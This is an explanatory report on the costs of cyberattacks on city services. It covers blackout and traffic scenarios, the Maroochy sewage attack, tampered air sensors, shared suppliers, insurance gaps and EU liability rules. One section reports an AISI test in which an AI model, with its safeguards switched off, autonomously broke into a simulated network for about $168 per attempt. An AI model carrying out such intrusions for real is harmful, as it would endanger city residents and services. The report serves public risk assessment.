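Analysts can fill in *A*\* from official tables of what industries buy from each other, which is much of the model's appeal. The model estimates lost sales, which overstate the loss to the economy. If a warehouse loses $100 of sales but saves $40 on fuel and packaging, it accounts for only $60 of the economy's loss, and the model counts the other $40 separately as its suppliers' lost sales.

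The same tables can make the model badly wrong about electricity. A bakery might spend 3% of its budget on power, but a power cut stops all its ovens. In this form, the model counts only the orders that the bakery stops placing with its suppliers and leaves out the bread that its customers cannot buy. Jan Oosterhaven's 2017 paper *On the Limited Usability of the Inoperability IO Model* makes a criticism of this kind. The model also assumes that nobody finds another supplier, which raises its estimate of the losses. It gives a reasonable first guess for a traffic jam, but its estimate for a long blackout could be far too low or too high.

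### Stalled cars in Manhattan and a blackout in 15 states

*Cyberphysical Risks of Hacked Internet-Connected Vehicles*, published in 2019 by Skanda Vivek and colleagues, estimates that an attacker could stop traffic in Manhattan at rush hour by disabling about 20% of the cars on the road at once. The street network would break into islands of a few blocks, and nobody could drive across town. Disabling 10% would slow traffic enough to obstruct ambulances and fire engines. No city has recorded disruption on this scale from a cyberattack.

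The sharp change comes from how stalled cars block a street. Traffic can pass one stalled car on a two-lane street, but not two side by side. Imagine a block with 15 rows of two cars, bumper to bumper, where each car stalls independently. If 10% stall, the chance that at least one row is fully blocked is

$$1-(1-0.1^2)^{15}\approx14\%.$$

If 20% of cars stall, 46% of streets are blocked, more than three times the share blocked when 10% stall. In an infinite square grid, long routes disappear when half the streets are blocked, so 46% is close to the limit. Vivek's model differs from this simplified street, but the same effect drives his result.

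The study assumes that the attacker can stop all these cars at the same moment, which would require a flaw shared by a large part of the fleet. It does not estimate how likely this is. It also leaves out crashes and panic, which would worsen the disruption, and tow trucks, which would reduce it within hours. Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing cars among many separate networks, so that one intrusion could not reach enough of them to cause such disruption.

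The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published the best-known grid scenario, *Business Blackout*, in 2015. In it, malware infects power station control rooms in the north-eastern United States and destroys 50 generators. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without power. Some regain power within a day, while others wait for weeks. The estimated loss is $243 billion, or about $2,600 per person affected, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

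These figures measure the economic output lost over several years compared with normal growth, and they depend almost entirely on the assumption that the attack destroys generators. An operator can restart a power station that an intruder has switched off, but replacing a burnt-out generator may take months. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technologically possible.

In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches by hand. This does not rule out a longer blackout, but an estimate for an attack that destroys equipment is of little use to a city assessing one that only switches equipment off.

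Neither scenario involves an error by an AI model. The input attacks most similar to the Lloyd's scenario are the simulated attacks on demand forecasts and the fake discount in London. These could cause local power cuts but would not burn out generators.

### Sewage and false air readings

The clearest environmental damage from a cyberattack on a city service happened in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in early 2000. A contractor's former employee used a laptop and a radio to interfere with the district's sewage pumps over about three months. Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life and turning a creek black. The attacker went to prison for two years, and the court ordered him to repay the council about A$13,000 for the cleanup.

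Clean-up bills like this one are a poor measure of environmental harm because they leave out losses such as the dead fish and the months in which residents avoided the creek.

A power cut can release far more sewage than the Maroochy attack, which one man carried out by radio. In August 2003, an accidental blackout across much of the north-eastern United States stopped pumping stations and treatment plants in New York, and hundreds of millions of gallons of untreated sewage entered the city's waterways, on the order of a thousand times the Maroochy spill. A city may therefore prevent more sewage pollution from cyberattacks by buying backup generators for its pumps than by improving their control software, although it would need both to protect against an attacker who targets the pumps directly.

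False pollution readings cause harm when people base decisions on them. In 2018 a Chinese court convicted 16 people of tampering with six air-quality stations in the city of Linfen. The culprits worked for the city's environmental bureau, and its former head organised the tampering to make the air look cleaner. They interfered with the equipment about 100 times in a year. Their methods, such as blocking the air inlets and spraying the instruments with water, injected false data without any hacking.

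Suppose a city warns people with asthma when the average reading from three stations exceeds 75 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. If all three should read 90 but someone makes one read 30, the average falls to 70 and no warning goes out. The median, the middle of the three readings, stays at 90. Using the median costs nothing and protects against someone who controls a single station, but not against a bureau chief who controls all of them. Inspectors from another agency, or residents with their own cheap sensors, would be a better check on the bureau chief.

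A pollution forecasting model trained on the same false readings could predict clean air on polluted days. These errors would continue after someone cleared the inlet, until engineers found and removed the bad data.

### Why losses can be smaller than estimated, or much larger

Simple estimates usually ignore how people adapt to disruption. For example, a factory that loses power on Tuesday can run an extra shift on Saturday. In a 2007 study of a hypothetical total blackout of Los Angeles, Adam Rose and colleagues found that customers could reduce their business losses by as much as 86% through such measures, and that knock-on losses were moderate. An 86% reduction would lower the $12.2 million loss in the freight example to $1.7 million.

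Some losses can't be made up later. A shop can sell tomorrow what it failed to sell today, but a restaurant can't serve yesterday's dinners and a driver can't recover the 15 minutes lost in traffic. The loss in the congestion example is almost entirely time, so catching up would barely reduce it. Substitution would reduce it if some drivers took the train or worked from home.

An attack's duration affects its daily cost because stocks run out. A supermarket with enough generator fuel for a two-day power outage loses little on the first day but may lose all its frozen food on the third. Multiplying a fixed daily cost by the number of days will therefore overstate the cost of short attacks and understate that of long ones.

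Comparing such daily costs with the size of the economy helps show whether they are plausible. The opinion piece *As governments shun ransomware payments, cyberattacks may cost taxpayers even more*, in The Hill, says that Costa Rica's economy was reportedly losing about $30 million a day after an attack on its government in 2022. The country produced roughly $190 million a day, so the claim implies that locked government computers stopped nearly a sixth of all economic activity. Customs delays held up trade, but much of that trade presumably happened later.

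Shared suppliers are the main reason to fear larger losses, because an attack on one supplier can disrupt services in many cities, even if those cities made no mistakes themselves. In November 2025, a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a service that many American cities and counties used to send emergency alerts to residents' phones.

Sharing a supplier can make it much more likely that many cities fail in the same year. In one hypothetical group of 100 cities, each city has its own supplier and an independent 1% chance of a serious attack each year. In a second group, all 100 cities use one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of an attack that stops all their systems. The expected number of affected cities is one a year in both groups, but the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million in the first group and 1% in the second.

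When ten cities are disrupted at once, they can't take in each other's dispatchers, as Solano County took in Suisun City's, and they compete for the same few recovery firms. They therefore lose some of the substitutes that keep losses small after an attack on one city. A good shared supplier can still be the safer choice for a small town that couldn't afford competent security staff, if the supplier's chance of failure is low enough to make up for this disadvantage.

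### An attack for $168

A city's expected annual damage also depends on how many people can afford to attack it, and the cost of attacking has fallen quickly. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months designing and securing. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

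OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and that the fastest cost about $50. The median for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Winona County's ransom would cover 765 attempts at $168 each, so an extortionist whose only expense was the model could break even with one success in that many attempts. Small towns that once did not justify a week of a skilled criminal's work could therefore become worthwhile targets.

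A real attack would be harder than this for several reasons. AISI switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public from using these models for hacking. The range had no active defenders to notice the intruder and disconnect it during those 15 hours, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A criminal also has to negotiate, launder the money and avoid arrest. Zero Energy imitates an office network, so the result does not show that a model could safely or usefully operate a city's pumps.

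However, AISI built the range to follow good security practice, which many cities don't. Hamilton, for example, had not finished installing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A city could also use the same kind of model to look for weaknesses in its own systems at the same low price, but it would still need staff to fix them.

Better prevention can be worth its cost even when attacks are uncommon. Middletown's new security contracts cost $202,200 a year. If an attack would cost $2.5 million, as St. Paul's did, the contracts pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by about eight percentage points. For a loss of $18.2 million, like Baltimore's, a reduction of about one point is enough. The case for the contracts becomes stronger if AI makes attacks more frequent, because there is more risk to reduce.

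### Who pays, and who has to prevent attacks

Taxpayers have paid most of the recorded costs. Insurance covered about $50,000 of Winona County's ransom, and the other $78,000 or so came from local taxes. According to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*, Minnesota gave St. Paul $1.2 million in disaster assistance, so taxpayers across the state covered nearly half of the city's costs. In Nevada, by contrast, the state's insurer paid for the contractors.

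Hamilton's insurer rejected the city's claim for C$5 million, a figure reported by CHCH, because the city had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. Global News reported that the insurer had asked for it in late 2022, more than a year before the attack. One councillor complained that staff had never told the council. Insurance conditions like this give cities a strong reason to improve their security, but only if the people who control the budget know about them. Full payment of the claim would have covered only 27% of the cost.

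Insurance also covers only a small part of many other losses. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurers pay $21.4 billion of the $243 billion loss, or 9%. *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders at organisations that run physical equipment. The survey was commissioned by Claroty, which sells security for such equipment. Organisations that had lost money in an attack on their operations reported an average loss of $1.04 million, yet only 23% of respondents listed an insurance claim among the results of their worst incident.

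Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, reports Cyberwrite's comparison of 26 major incidents with a benchmark for the largest claims. Cyberwrite sells risk estimates to insurers, and losses from 26 well-documented disasters will naturally look large beside claims from ordinary years.

An insurance policy may also exclude attacks based on who carried them out. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Officials reportedly suspect Iran-backed hackers of carrying out the attacks on American water controllers, but those attacks were probably too small to trigger such an exclusion. A state-backed attack that caused a large blackout would be much more likely to do so, and governments and residents could then bear the biggest losses.

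Vendors have usually paid the least, although they are often in the best position to prevent an attack. A manufacturer can make every controller it sells require a new password, so that customers don't each have to remember to change it. European law is moving some of the responsibility to vendors. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to supply them with secure default settings and fix security flaws. A new product liability directive will let injured people claim from the manufacturer of a defective product even if a hacker's actions contributed to the harm. It covers software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A city can't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its own network, so it would still have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

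Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, including, where appropriate, through measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for these uses.

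The provider, normally the company that develops the system, has to do most of the work. It can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The city, as the user, has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

The number of city systems this will cover depends on what counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes these as components that protect people or infrastructure but that the service can run without, such as water-pressure monitors. A model that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure would easily qualify, but one that only shortens queues at a junction might not, even though an attacker could use it to delay an ambulance.
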